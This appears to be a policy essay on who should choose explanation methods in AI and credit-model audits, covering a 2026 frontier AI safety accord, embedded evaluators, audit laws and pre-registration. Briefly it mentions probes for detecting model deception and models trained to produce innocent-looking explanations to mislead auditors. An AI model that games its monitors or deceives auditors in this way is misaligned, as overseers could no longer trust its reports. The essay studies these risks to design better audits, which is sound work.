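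On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on the safety of frontier models. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for each company to run internal controls, a separate internal team to check them, an outsider to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone involved.

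Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* gives the text of the third layer. Each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

This clause settles only the first of the four powers, and only narrowly. The auditor is to ask whether the company's controls work as the company intended. If a developer uses a probe to detect when its model is being deceptive, for example, an auditor could confirm that the probe runs properly without asking whether a different interpretability tool would have found more. The clause leaves open who chooses the auditor's methods and who runs them. Reports go to the board committee, with no stated right to publish.

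Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and one might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter entry requirements, but anyone can check the accord's text for these omissions.

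The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. There are no penalties for missing the December deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies are therefore due to pick their auditors before the control standards are due.

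### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluation would bring outsiders much closer by having them work inside the company for long periods, alongside its staff. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow the development of more capable models, and proposed embedded evaluation so that outsiders could verify that a company had slowed down. Krywko reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. The company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

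Brundage and colleagues had suggested embedded auditors in January as a simple way to monitor a company continuously. They noted that US regulators already do something similar at nuclear power plants and at banks whose failure would threaten the financial system.

For explanation methods, the main attraction is that an embedded evaluator could see the work before it became a report. If a team tried four methods and dropped three, the evaluator might well notice, whereas an auditor who arrived a month later would have to find this in the logs. But this benefit comes from access rather than from choosing the method. As Krywko describes it, the proposal covers what evaluators could see and publish, but doesn't mention who would choose their methods.

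Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need access to people even more than to documents. He told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. But he worries that embedded auditors will befriend the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrust the company's right to redact. Edwards expects the company to base its redactions on political and commercial considerations. A finding about a model's internal workings could easily count as proprietary.

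Rotating the evaluators might limit the friendships, but each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems from scratch. Embedding evaluators therefore helps them notice explanation shopping but doesn't guarantee that they will object to it.

### Objections and replies

Developers usually worry first about their trade secrets. White-box access is especially sensitive, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to outsiders under controlled conditions. Before a merger, for example, a "clean team" may study a rival's confidential data while staying out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. AI auditors could likewise work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, with each auditor seeing only part of the system.

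Technical safeguards are less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that lets an evaluator and a company work together without revealing their secrets to each other, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. A company could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique for proving a statement about its model without revealing anything else. Such proofs cover only data and operations specified in advance, so an auditor who wanted to switch reference groups after seeing something odd would need the company to produce another proof. Zero-knowledge proofs would therefore restrict the freedom that the auditor is supposed to have. For now, working on the company's premises looks like the better compromise.

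Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. The authors roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, as Basu noted, so even the highest estimate would be a tiny part of its budget. Staff time and delayed releases may cost more than the fee. Desai warns, however, against making audits so expensive that small developers cannot take part. The authors propose using cheaper levels where the risks are lower. They also hope automation will reduce costs, but concede that auditors may spend the savings on more computing power as the stakes rise.

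The shortage of qualified people is harder to answer. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, since it cannot audit a role it does not understand. Many suitable people have worked for frontier developers or own shares in them, so strict rules on independence shrink the pool further. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor bring in specialists from other firms, and would train academic researchers to help. They would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks but not lead the audit, and would bar lead auditors from holding a direct stake in the company. These measures would take time, and the signatories of the White House accord have until the end of December. An auditor without the experts to build its own tools may end up using the developer's tools and settings, and its right to choose would then make little difference.

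Auditors can also be biased, and they can shop for explanations as easily as developers can. One may use SHAP for everything because her firm has built its software around it. Another may want to find faults because he distrusts the industry or wants to build his reputation. On the scorecard with two reference groups, an auditor who wanted to criticise the bank's use of income could compare the applicant with all applicants, and his calculations would be correct.

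The proposal contains several safeguards against an auditor's bias towards a favourite tool. Auditors would document their work so that others could repeat it, and the company could correct errors and have its objections recorded. An oversight body could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Researchers could also measure whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This last check is the most useful because two auditors with different habits would disagree, whereas repeating one auditor's work would not expose the bias.

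Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that rigid standards turn audits into box-ticking, while loose ones let companies shop for favorable opinions and auditors cut corners. Their case for the auditor is strongest where the developer would otherwise choose after seeing the results, and weaker where the auditor can do the same. They suggest that auditors, too, should record their questions, metrics and criteria before seeing the results.

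## The case for a public rule-maker's choice

Developers and auditors can both choose an explanation method because it gives the results they want. Some people would therefore have a regulator, a legislature or a standards body prescribe the method for everyone.

If a public rule-maker chooses the method, results become comparable. Suppose two banks use identical scorecards but different reference groups, as Regulation B allows. A reader of both banks' reports could conclude that the first refuses people mostly over card use and the second mostly over income. If the regulator prescribed one reference group, a difference between the reports would reflect a difference between the scorecards or the applicants.

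A prescribed method also leaves less to bargain over. An auditor who depends on the bank's fee may change her reference group if the bank objects to it. If the law fixes the group, she cannot change it under pressure from the bank or on her own after seeing the results.

### Agreed methods for each type of use

Goethals and colleagues want governments to take the choice of explanation method away from companies when their interests clash with those of the person receiving the explanation. They don't expect any one method to be best everywhere, so they propose a public agreement on which method to use in each situation. Loan refusals might need a different method from medical diagnoses. The people affected would have a say in the agreement, and independent auditors would check that companies followed it.

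A company might have a good motive for choosing one explanation over another, such as avoiding one that reinforces a stereotype. Goethals and colleagues doubt that unregulated companies should make such decisions even then.

Because a worldwide agreement would take time, Goethals and colleagues suggest that regulators first require companies to disclose their explanation method and its settings. A bank that had disclosed its reference group could not quietly switch to another when the first gave awkward results. But it would not have to disclose the methods it tried and dropped, and Goethals and colleagues accept that some room for manipulation would remain. They also want models that people can understand without an explanation method to get more attention for high-stakes decisions.

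Goethals and colleagues leave open the hardest question, which is what method suits each situation. They ask researchers to propose tools and help design the process for choosing. A rule-maker would also have to specify more than the technique, because a developer told to use SHAP could still choose the reference group and other settings that can change the explanation.

### Aiming the explanation at the conflict of interest

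In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), the economists Blattner, Nelson and Spiess use a game between a regulator and a lender to study what a rule-maker should ask for. The regulator first decides which kinds of model to allow and what explanation to demand. The lender then builds a credit-scoring model whose explanation must pass the regulator's audit.

In their lending example, the regulator wants scores that predict repayment as accurately as possible, but the lender wants inflated scores. Government deposit insurance protects the lender from part of the cost of bad loans, so the lender would like to approve more risky applicants than the regulator would. The lender may also earn high fees from people who use most of their available credit, which gives it a reason to inflate their scores in particular.

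The regulator cannot just read a complex model, because it may have hundreds of inputs and even the people who built it would struggle to describe it fully. The regulator may also lack the staff or legal power to demand more information, or the lender may have trade secrets to protect. Blattner and colleagues therefore assume that the regulator sees only a few numbers summarizing the model, and many different models can have the same summary.

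An invented case based on their example shows why the regulator's choice of numbers matters. Half of all applicants have defaulted before, and one in five uses most of their available credit, but the two facts are unrelated. The lender wants to raise the scores of these heavy credit users by 10 points relative to everyone else's, and the regulator may ask for two averages.

A general-purpose summary would use whichever division of the applicants reveals most about the scores overall. If both facts affect scores about equally, that is past default, because it splits the applicants evenly. The regulator would then see the average score of people who have defaulted and of people who haven't. The lender can add 8 points to every heavy user's score and take 2 points from everyone else's. In both groups, the average changes by

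0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0

so the regulator sees exactly what an honest model would have produced. If it asks instead for the averages of heavy users and of everyone else, the first will be 8 points too high and the second 2 points too low. The lender would fail the audit, so it builds the honest model.

Blattner and colleagues call the second kind of summary a targeted explainer. It can remove the distortion completely if it contains at least as many numbers as there are separate ways the lender's wishes differ from the regulator's. Their example has two such differences, higher scores in general and higher scores for heavy users. If the lender also had a special interest in heavy users who had defaulted before, two averages would no longer be enough.

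The regulator could instead ban complex models. It could then read the whole model and remove every distortion, but the lender could no longer use much of what its data reveal about who repays. In a 2023 version of the paper, Blattner and colleagues derive the condition under which a ban is the worse option. Let L be the score the lender would choose freely, and R the score the regulator would choose. For any quantity h that varies between applicants, let E(h) be the mean squared error that remains when a weighted sum of a few inputs approximates h as closely as it can. Under a ban, the regulator gets the best simple approximation to R and loses E(R). With a complex model and a required explanation, the lender has to correct whatever part of L − R the explanation captures, so the regulator loses only E(L − R). The explanation is better for the regulator when

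E(L − R) < E(R)

which means that the disagreement is easier to summarise than the ideal score itself. The same reasoning tells the regulator which inputs to ask about, namely those that best capture L − R. If it is worried about a gap between minority and other applicants, it should ask about the inputs that best predict which group someone belongs to, even if other inputs predict repayment better.

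A third option would be to ignore explanations and punish lenders whose borrowers default too often. But a recession can also cause defaults, and the regulator may be unable to tell whether they came from a bad model or bad luck. Honest lenders might protect themselves by refusing to lend to anyone who looked risky.

The case for targeting depends on strong assumptions. The regulator must know how the lender's interests differ from its own and what an honest model's summary would look like. The lender must be unable to falsify the summary, and failing the audit must cost it so much that it never takes the risk. The first assumption matters most in practice. If the regulator in the invented case had been worried about past defaults, it would have asked for the two averages that hide the distortion.

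Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on the credit files of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained a model made of many decision trees to predict repayment from 518 inputs, and set aside a fifth of the files to measure the results. Each explanation was a weighted sum of five inputs. The hypothetical regulator wanted a smaller gap between the scores of minority and other applicants. The lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85 percent.

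| Model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Mean squared error of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no explanation required | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general best-fit explanation | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.04 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, as the lender would build it | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, as the regulator would build it | 1.00 | 0.1142 |

Requiring either explanation gave a smaller gap and better predictions than either simple model. The general explanation closed 3.68 points of the gap and targeting closed another 0.83, so most of the improvement came from requiring an explanation at all. In a second test, the regulator cared about accuracy in a recession, and the choice of explanation hardly mattered. The error fell from 0.1778 with no explanation to 0.1564 with the general one and 0.1555 with the targeted one. All these figures are calculated assuming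 the lender responds exactly as the theory predicts, so they are not evidence of how real lenders would behave.

The model gives a good reason to fit the explanation to the suspected conflict of interest, and the lender is the party one would trust least to do that. It gives less reason to prefer a regulator to an outside auditor, because the regulator in the model also carries out the audit. An auditor who understood the lender's incentives could ask for the same two averages. The regulator's advantage is that it can announce its demand before the lender builds anything and can punish a failure.

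### What existing rules prescribe

Legislators have mostly not prescribed an explanation method. The table covers AI audit rules in New York City, the European Union and three US states, and a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Rule | What it settles about audits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | The formula, and the groups to compare | In force; enforcement began in July 2023 |
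| EU Digital Services Act | The standard of proof | In force |
| EU AI Act | The Commission's power to evaluate general-purpose models | In force; enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Official approval of methods that auditors propose | Bill, not enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits, access and publication | Enacted in 2026 |
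| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A process for writing standards; a register of auditors | Enacted in 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | A study of how to license auditors | Enacted in 2026 |

New York City has come closest to prescribing a method. Its law covers employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must test the tool within the year before its use, and the employer must publish a summary. Under the city's rules, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the "selection rate of the most selected category". If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race. This is a behavioural test, so it can show that a tool favours men but not why.

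The city set no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law. Many employers have published nothing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. A common formula makes the published reports easier to compare, but it does little good if employers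 can decide that the law doesn't apply to their tools.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits "at their own expense and at least once a year". The audits cover the platforms' legal duties, including managing the risks of their recommendation algorithms. The European Commission's rules for these audits require a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence. The platforms choose and pay the auditors, who select methods that suit the risks of each check.

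Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this when the information from a developer is insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". With enough access, the Commission could run whichever explanation method it preferred instead of relying on the developer's choice.

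The Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories promise evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" and agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already accepted as safe, or if they search properly and find nobody qualified. The standard can rise as methods improve, but developers and regulators may disagree about which methods meet it.

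The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of audit. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety framework. The auditor would have to use "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", few of which exist yet for interpretability tools. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed independent verification organisation to assess whether the framework itself was good enough.

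To get a licence, an auditing organisation would submit a plan setting out the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposed to use. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for assessments and could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate. Explanation shopping would still be possible if the Under Secretary approved different methods for two organisations, because a developer could hire the one whose methods suited it.

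Six House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, one of the sponsors was pressing for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). None of the AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). OpenAI has endorsed the requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

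States have moved faster. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on some of these laws, describes the actions of three states in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Illinois requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year. California is to convene working groups to write standards and procedures for auditors, and bans anyone not on a state register from offering AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. California's working groups could decide how much freedom auditors have over methods, but Congress may act first. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for audits of catastrophic risk, and its sponsors name the Illinois law among those they want to override (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)).

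### Fixing the question instead of the method

A method written into law can become outdated, and a regulator that prescribed SHAP today might need years to replace it. A fixed method also draws attention away from what it doesn't measure. New York's formula covers sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer that watches only its published ratios could miss discrimination by age or disability. Developers who know the method in advance can build their models to do well on it.

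Supporters of public rules can reply that a rule-maker could set the question and the strength of evidence required, and let the auditor choose the technique. For example, a regulator could ask whether a lender's model treats women worse than men with the same chance of repaying, and require a test that can detect a difference of two percentage points. The Digital Services Act's audits already work roughly like this.

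The FRONTIER Act would deal with ageing methods through licences. Each verification organisation (IVO) would have to explain in its plan how its methods will keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if "evolution of technology renders the IVO's methods obsolete". But an IVO could also lose its licence for departing from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, which may discourage it from trying anything new.

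Approving methods takes expertise, and the new office might not have enough. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the office's duties, which include licensing auditors, reviewing incident reports and advising on emergency orders. Many of the regulations would be due within 180 days. The Under Secretary could consult expert panels on licences, but an office that fell behind might approve whatever methods the applicants proposed.

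Leaving the technique open also brings back some problems that a common method was supposed to solve. Two auditors can answer the same question differently, and a bank can again argue for the method it prefers. A more precise question reduces these problems. For feature attributions, the reference group is part of the question. A regulator could specify one without mentioning SHAP, and the rule would still make sense after SHAP fell out of use.

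Even then, the rule would need careful wording. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation showed that "applicants who narrowly passed" can mean more than one group, so a rule that used only that phrase would leave the choice of group to whoever ran the method.

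## The case for fixing the method before results are seen

Developers, auditors and regulators can all choose an explanation method because they like what it shows. Supporters of pre-registration would therefore let any competent party pick the method, as long as that party commits to a full plan before seeing any results.

Scientists use pre-registration to guard against p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses and reporting only those with a significant result. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of p-hacking for explanations, in which an analyst searches through models of similar accuracy for one with a convenient explanation. The paper presents no case of anyone doing this outside an experiment, but it shows that automated tools make the search easy.

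### How selection lowers a score

Suppose that five explanation methods each score how much harm a loan model does to women, and that the true score is 50. Each method's score contains a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The five errors are independent. A developer that picks one method in advance will get 50 on average. If it runs all five and reports the lowest score, it will get on average

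50 − 1.16 × 10 ≈ 38.4

The lowest of five normal draws is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The reported score is almost 12 points too low, even though nobody has altered a figure and none of the methods is biased.

Real methods often share some errors, for example because they all use the same unrepresentative sample of applicants. If any two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.5, half the variance of each error is common to all five methods, and choosing between methods cannot change that half. The other half has a standard deviation of 10 × √0.5 ≈ 7.1 points, so the lowest score averages 50 − 1.16 × 7.1 ≈ 41.8.

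| Methods tried | Factor | Average lowest score, independent errors | Average lowest score, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 34.6 | 39.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 31.3 | 36.8 |

The first few extra methods raise the chance of passing the most. If the model had to score below 40 to pass, it would pass about 16 percent of the time with one method chosen in advance, and about 58 percent of the time with the lowest of five independent scores.

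A reader who knows how many methods the developer tried can correct for some of this. If the developer reports 38.4 as the lowest of five scores, the reader can add 11.6 to get 50. If 38.4 was the lowest of twenty, the best guess is about 57. A reader who doesn't know the number can't tell either case from a fair score of 38.4. The correction is rough because it depends on the size and correlation of the errors, and because the lowest of five scores varies by almost 7 points from one audit to the next. It would be better to see all five scores, whose average varies by only about 4.5 points if the errors are independent.

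This arithmetic assumes that all the methods are meant to measure the same thing. Comparisons with the scorecard's two reference groups addressed different questions, so there was no error to correct. Pre-registration would have made the bank choose its question before knowing which answer would suit it, but would not have made either answer more accurate. Pre-registration also doesn't help against a method that always gives flattering scores, because a developer that knows this can openly commit to the method in advance.

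### What a plan would contain

A pre-registered audit plan has to be precise enough that two people following it would do the same thing. Here is what one might look like for the bank whose auditor suspected that part-time work counted against applicants.

| Item | Example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Part-time work is rarely a main reason for refusing a personal loan | Narrowing the claim after a bad result |
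| Method | SHAP, filling in unknown inputs from the reference group | Switching to a kinder method |
| Version and settings | A named software version, 20 listed random seeds, a fixed number of model runs per case | Rerunning the method until the result looks better |
| Reference group | Everyone who applied in 2025 | Changing the comparison |
| Cases | 200 refusals, drawn at random once the bank has fixed the model | Picking convenient refusals |
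| Pass mark | Part-time work is among the top four factors in fewer than 5 percent of the cases | Deciding afterwards what counts as rare |
| Deviations | The auditor dates and explains every change, and also reports the original analysis if she can run it | Quietly abandoning the plan |
| Publication | Every planned result | Leaving out the bad ones |

Several of these entries follow the advice of Hinns and colleagues, who want providers to disclose every setting and seed. If a method uses random numbers, they want the policy to fix the seeds in advance or require an average over many seeds. They also want limits on computation stated as a number of steps, because a limit in minutes gives different results on different computers. For counterfactuals, the plan should also include a rule for explanations that rank equally.

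The number of cases to check deserves as much thought as the method. If 8 percent of a provider's explanations were inconsistent with its claim, the rate among the hundred that Hinns and colleagues checked, a random sample of 10 would include none of them about 43 percent of the time, and a sample of 50 would include none less than 2 percent of the time.

Looking for signs of selection afterwards is a poor substitute for fixing the method in advance. Hinns and colleagues ran a counterfactual search with many different seeds, both with and without a ban on changing sensitive facts such as sex. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the explanations produced under the ban changed fewer facts on average, so they scored better on a common measure of quality. An auditor who relied on quality scores could easily have preferred the restricted explanations.

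For frontier models, the proposal by Brundage and colleagues and the AEF-1 standard already call for criteria fixed in advance, but only for evaluations in general. A plan for an explanation method would also have to specify details that matter less in a behavioural test, above all the reference group. Sharma and colleagues think pre-registered plans could work against X-hacking if they cover all the models and settings an automated search could try.

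### The record in medicine and psychology

The most striking figures in favour of pre-registration come from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them (57 percent) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards had been registered, and only 2 of them (8 percent) did.

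Before 2000, researchers could measure many outcomes and then present the most successful one as the main result. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 registered trials had a significant positive result on a measure of heart health other than their main outcome. Without registration, almost half of these trials might have reported a success, which is not far from the earlier rate.

The study still only compares trials from before and after 2000, so anything else that changed around then could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one other explanation, that newer trials compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because the share using placebos hardly changed. They also noted the argument that drug companies had fewer effective drugs in development.

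Other studies have found smaller effects or none. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. This may be because sponsors registered early the trials they expected to go well. Developers could do the same with audits if pre-registration were optional. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found that pre-registered studies did not have a lower share of positive results, although they had larger samples and more often calculated the required sample size in advance.

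Studies appear to be more rigorous when somebody else reviews the plan first. With a registered report, a journal assesses the plan and commits to publishing the study before any results are known. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and no less creative. Registered reports also tend to contain fewer positive findings. An audit could copy this arrangement by having an oversight body approve the plan and guarantee publication.

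Pre-registration is a weaker safeguard in an AI audit than in a drug trial. A trial's results don't exist when researchers register it, but a developer can run its own model at any time, so it could try five explanation methods in private and register the one it liked best. Drawing new cases after registration would help if that method had done well by luck, but not if it generally makes this kind of model look better than other methods do. Who chooses the method therefore still matters, even when the choice is registered in advance. Registration is most useful when the method is chosen by someone who has not yet been able to run the model, which will usually be the auditor.

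### Reporting results from every reasonable method

An auditor could commit to a list of methods instead of one and publish all the results. In the example with five independent scores, the reader would typically see a range from about 38 to about 62. No developer could then present 38 as the finding. The width of the range would also show how much the conclusion depends on the method.

Sharma and colleagues propose a version of this for checking published work. A reviewer with the original data runs an automated search over many plausible ways of building the model, plots the resulting explanations, and checks where the published one falls. An explanation at the far edge of the plot would be consistent with selection but would not prove it. They warn that a reviewer with limited computing power may search an unrepresentative set, and recommend using knowledge of the subject to narrow the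 search.

The list of methods and the rule for combining their results also need to be fixed in advance, because someone still has to choose what goes on the list. A developer could pad it with methods that rarely detect anything, so that one worrying result would look like an outlier among nine reassuring ones. A hostile auditor could add methods until one found a problem. With 20 independent methods, the highest score in the example would average almost 69, as far above the truth as the lowest is below it.

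Averaging results makes sense only when the methods are used to answer the same question. For the refused applicant, averaging the results from the two reference groups would describe how she differs from a mixture of all applicants and those who narrowly passed, a comparison nobody had asked for. The auditor should then report each result next to the question it answers. This makes reports longer, and readers in a hurry may still pick the result they prefer.

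### Proving which method the developer ran

A plan does little good if the developer can secretly depart from it. If the bank keeps its model confidential, an applicant cannot check that the bank explained the same model that refused her, or that it used the settings it had promised. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a cryptographic solution for LIME.

The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank cannot later find different weights that match it. The bank can commit to LIME's settings in the same way or publish them. When an applicant asks for a decision, the bank sends her the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that both came from the committed model and settings. She can check the proof without seeing the model.

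LIME alters copies of the case at random, so a bank could rerun it until it got an explanation it liked. ExpProof also prevents this by having the bank commit to one random number in advance and the applicant supply another with her request. The sum of the two numbers determines how the copies are altered, so neither side can steer the outcome.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three standard datasets, two of them about credit. For a neural network explained with ordinary LIME, producing a proof took at most about 90 seconds, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. But the networks had only two layers of 16 units each, and the other models consisted of five or six decision trees. These models are tiny even for bank lending, and far smaller than any frontier model.

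Zero-knowledge proofs are useful for pre-registration because they are rigid, although that is a drawback for an auditor who wants to change the plan. The proof cannot show that LIME was a good choice or reveal what the bank tried before it made the commitment. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that it does not protect against a developer that has trained the model itself to produce innocent-looking explanations. Such a developer has to know which explanation method to prepare for, and pre-registration may reveal this.

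### The stress-test debate

US bank regulators have spent two years arguing about whether to publish a test before banks take it. Each year, the Federal Reserve estimates how much capital each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Since 2020 the estimate has helped set how much capital the bank must hold, so a flattering result is worth a lot of money. The Federal Reserve used to publish the recession scenario in advance but only some information about its models. In December 2024 it announced changes, and the banks' trade groups sued for further changes. According to American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*, the groups argued that a test that sets binding requirements should go through public rulemaking.

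In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its stress test models and invite comments every year on the scenarios and any major changes to the models. A Federal Reserve (2025) memo lists what it would disclose, including equations, coefficients, known limitations and the alternatives its staff had considered, which are what explanation shopping conceals. The formal proposal, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), argues mainly that banks could plan better if they knew how much capital each line of business would require.

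Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve Board member, voted against the proposal and made the fullest case for secrecy. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. They could also make their balance sheets look safer for the test, or buy temporary loss protection that they could not maintain in a real crisis. If many banks did this, they would crowd into the same assets and create a new risk to the whole system. If they also stopped investing in their own risk models, the result would be what he called a "model monoculture".

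Barr also expected the public comments to favor lower capital requirements, because banks would object to features that raised their requirements and keep quiet about those that lowered them. He calculated that the proposed changes to three of the models would already have raised the banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Federal Reserve expected a change to a fourth model to offset most of this, but he doubted that the offset would last. Nobody could make the models secret again once they were public, and Barr complained that the Federal Reserve conceded in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

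*FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that in February 2026 the board kept banks' existing capital buffers in place until 2027. The board ran that year's test largely on the 2025 models while it collected comments. Barr dissented again, writing in his *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that public comment was already making the test stagnate because banks' buffers were now based on outdated results.

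On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board adopted the reforms by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), with Barr dissenting (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on a Chinese financial news site). From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's last two stress test results. It expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. The published models have not yet set any bank's buffer, so nobody can yet say how much banks will game them.

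The case applies only partly to AI audits. Banks know the test while they are still deciding what to buy, whereas pre-registration requires the auditor to commit to a method before seeing results, but not to tell the developer in advance. Preparation can also be useful. In the lending model by Blattner and colleagues, the regulator announces its demand early so that the lender will build a more honest model. Preparation does harm when a developer can improve the explanation without improving the model. That risk is greatest when the method poorly measures what the auditor cares about, and when the developer can keep changing the model after learning the method.

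### Sealed plans, random draws and follow-up tests

The simplest remedy is to keep the plan secret until the developer can no longer change the model. The auditor writes the plan and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it. The developer then commits to the model's weights, and the auditor reveals the plan. The public can check afterwards that neither side changed anything. But the developer cannot warn the auditor beforehand if she has misread what an input means, so the plan could allow a few days for written objections after the auditor reveals it, while the model stays fixed. Secrecy also becomes less effective if the auditor uses the same method each time. If she uses SHAP with the same reference group every year, the developer will be able to predict the plan by the third audit.

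A public list with a random draw would stay effective longer. A standards body might publish ten acceptable methods with their settings, and the auditor would draw from them after the developer had finalized the model. The two sides could each supply a random number, as in ExpProof, so that neither controlled the draw. If the developer had prepared for six of the ten methods, a single draw would pick one of those six 60 percent of the time. If the auditor drew three different methods, the developer would have prepared for all three only one time in six.

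These odds hold only if preparing for one method doesn't help with the others. Many methods share the same mathematics, so ten names on a list may amount to three or four distinct alternatives. Random draws also make audits harder to compare, because two banks with similar models may face different methods. The auditor could instead run several methods and count the worst result. The Federal Reserve will do something like this for banks with large trading operations. Each year, those banks will face two hypothetical market shocks and have to count the larger loss. The worst of several results is biased upwards, however, so the pass mark would have to allow for that.

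Choosing the cases at random takes less work than choosing the methods at random and has fewer drawbacks. Every plan should include it, even one that the auditor publishes in full.

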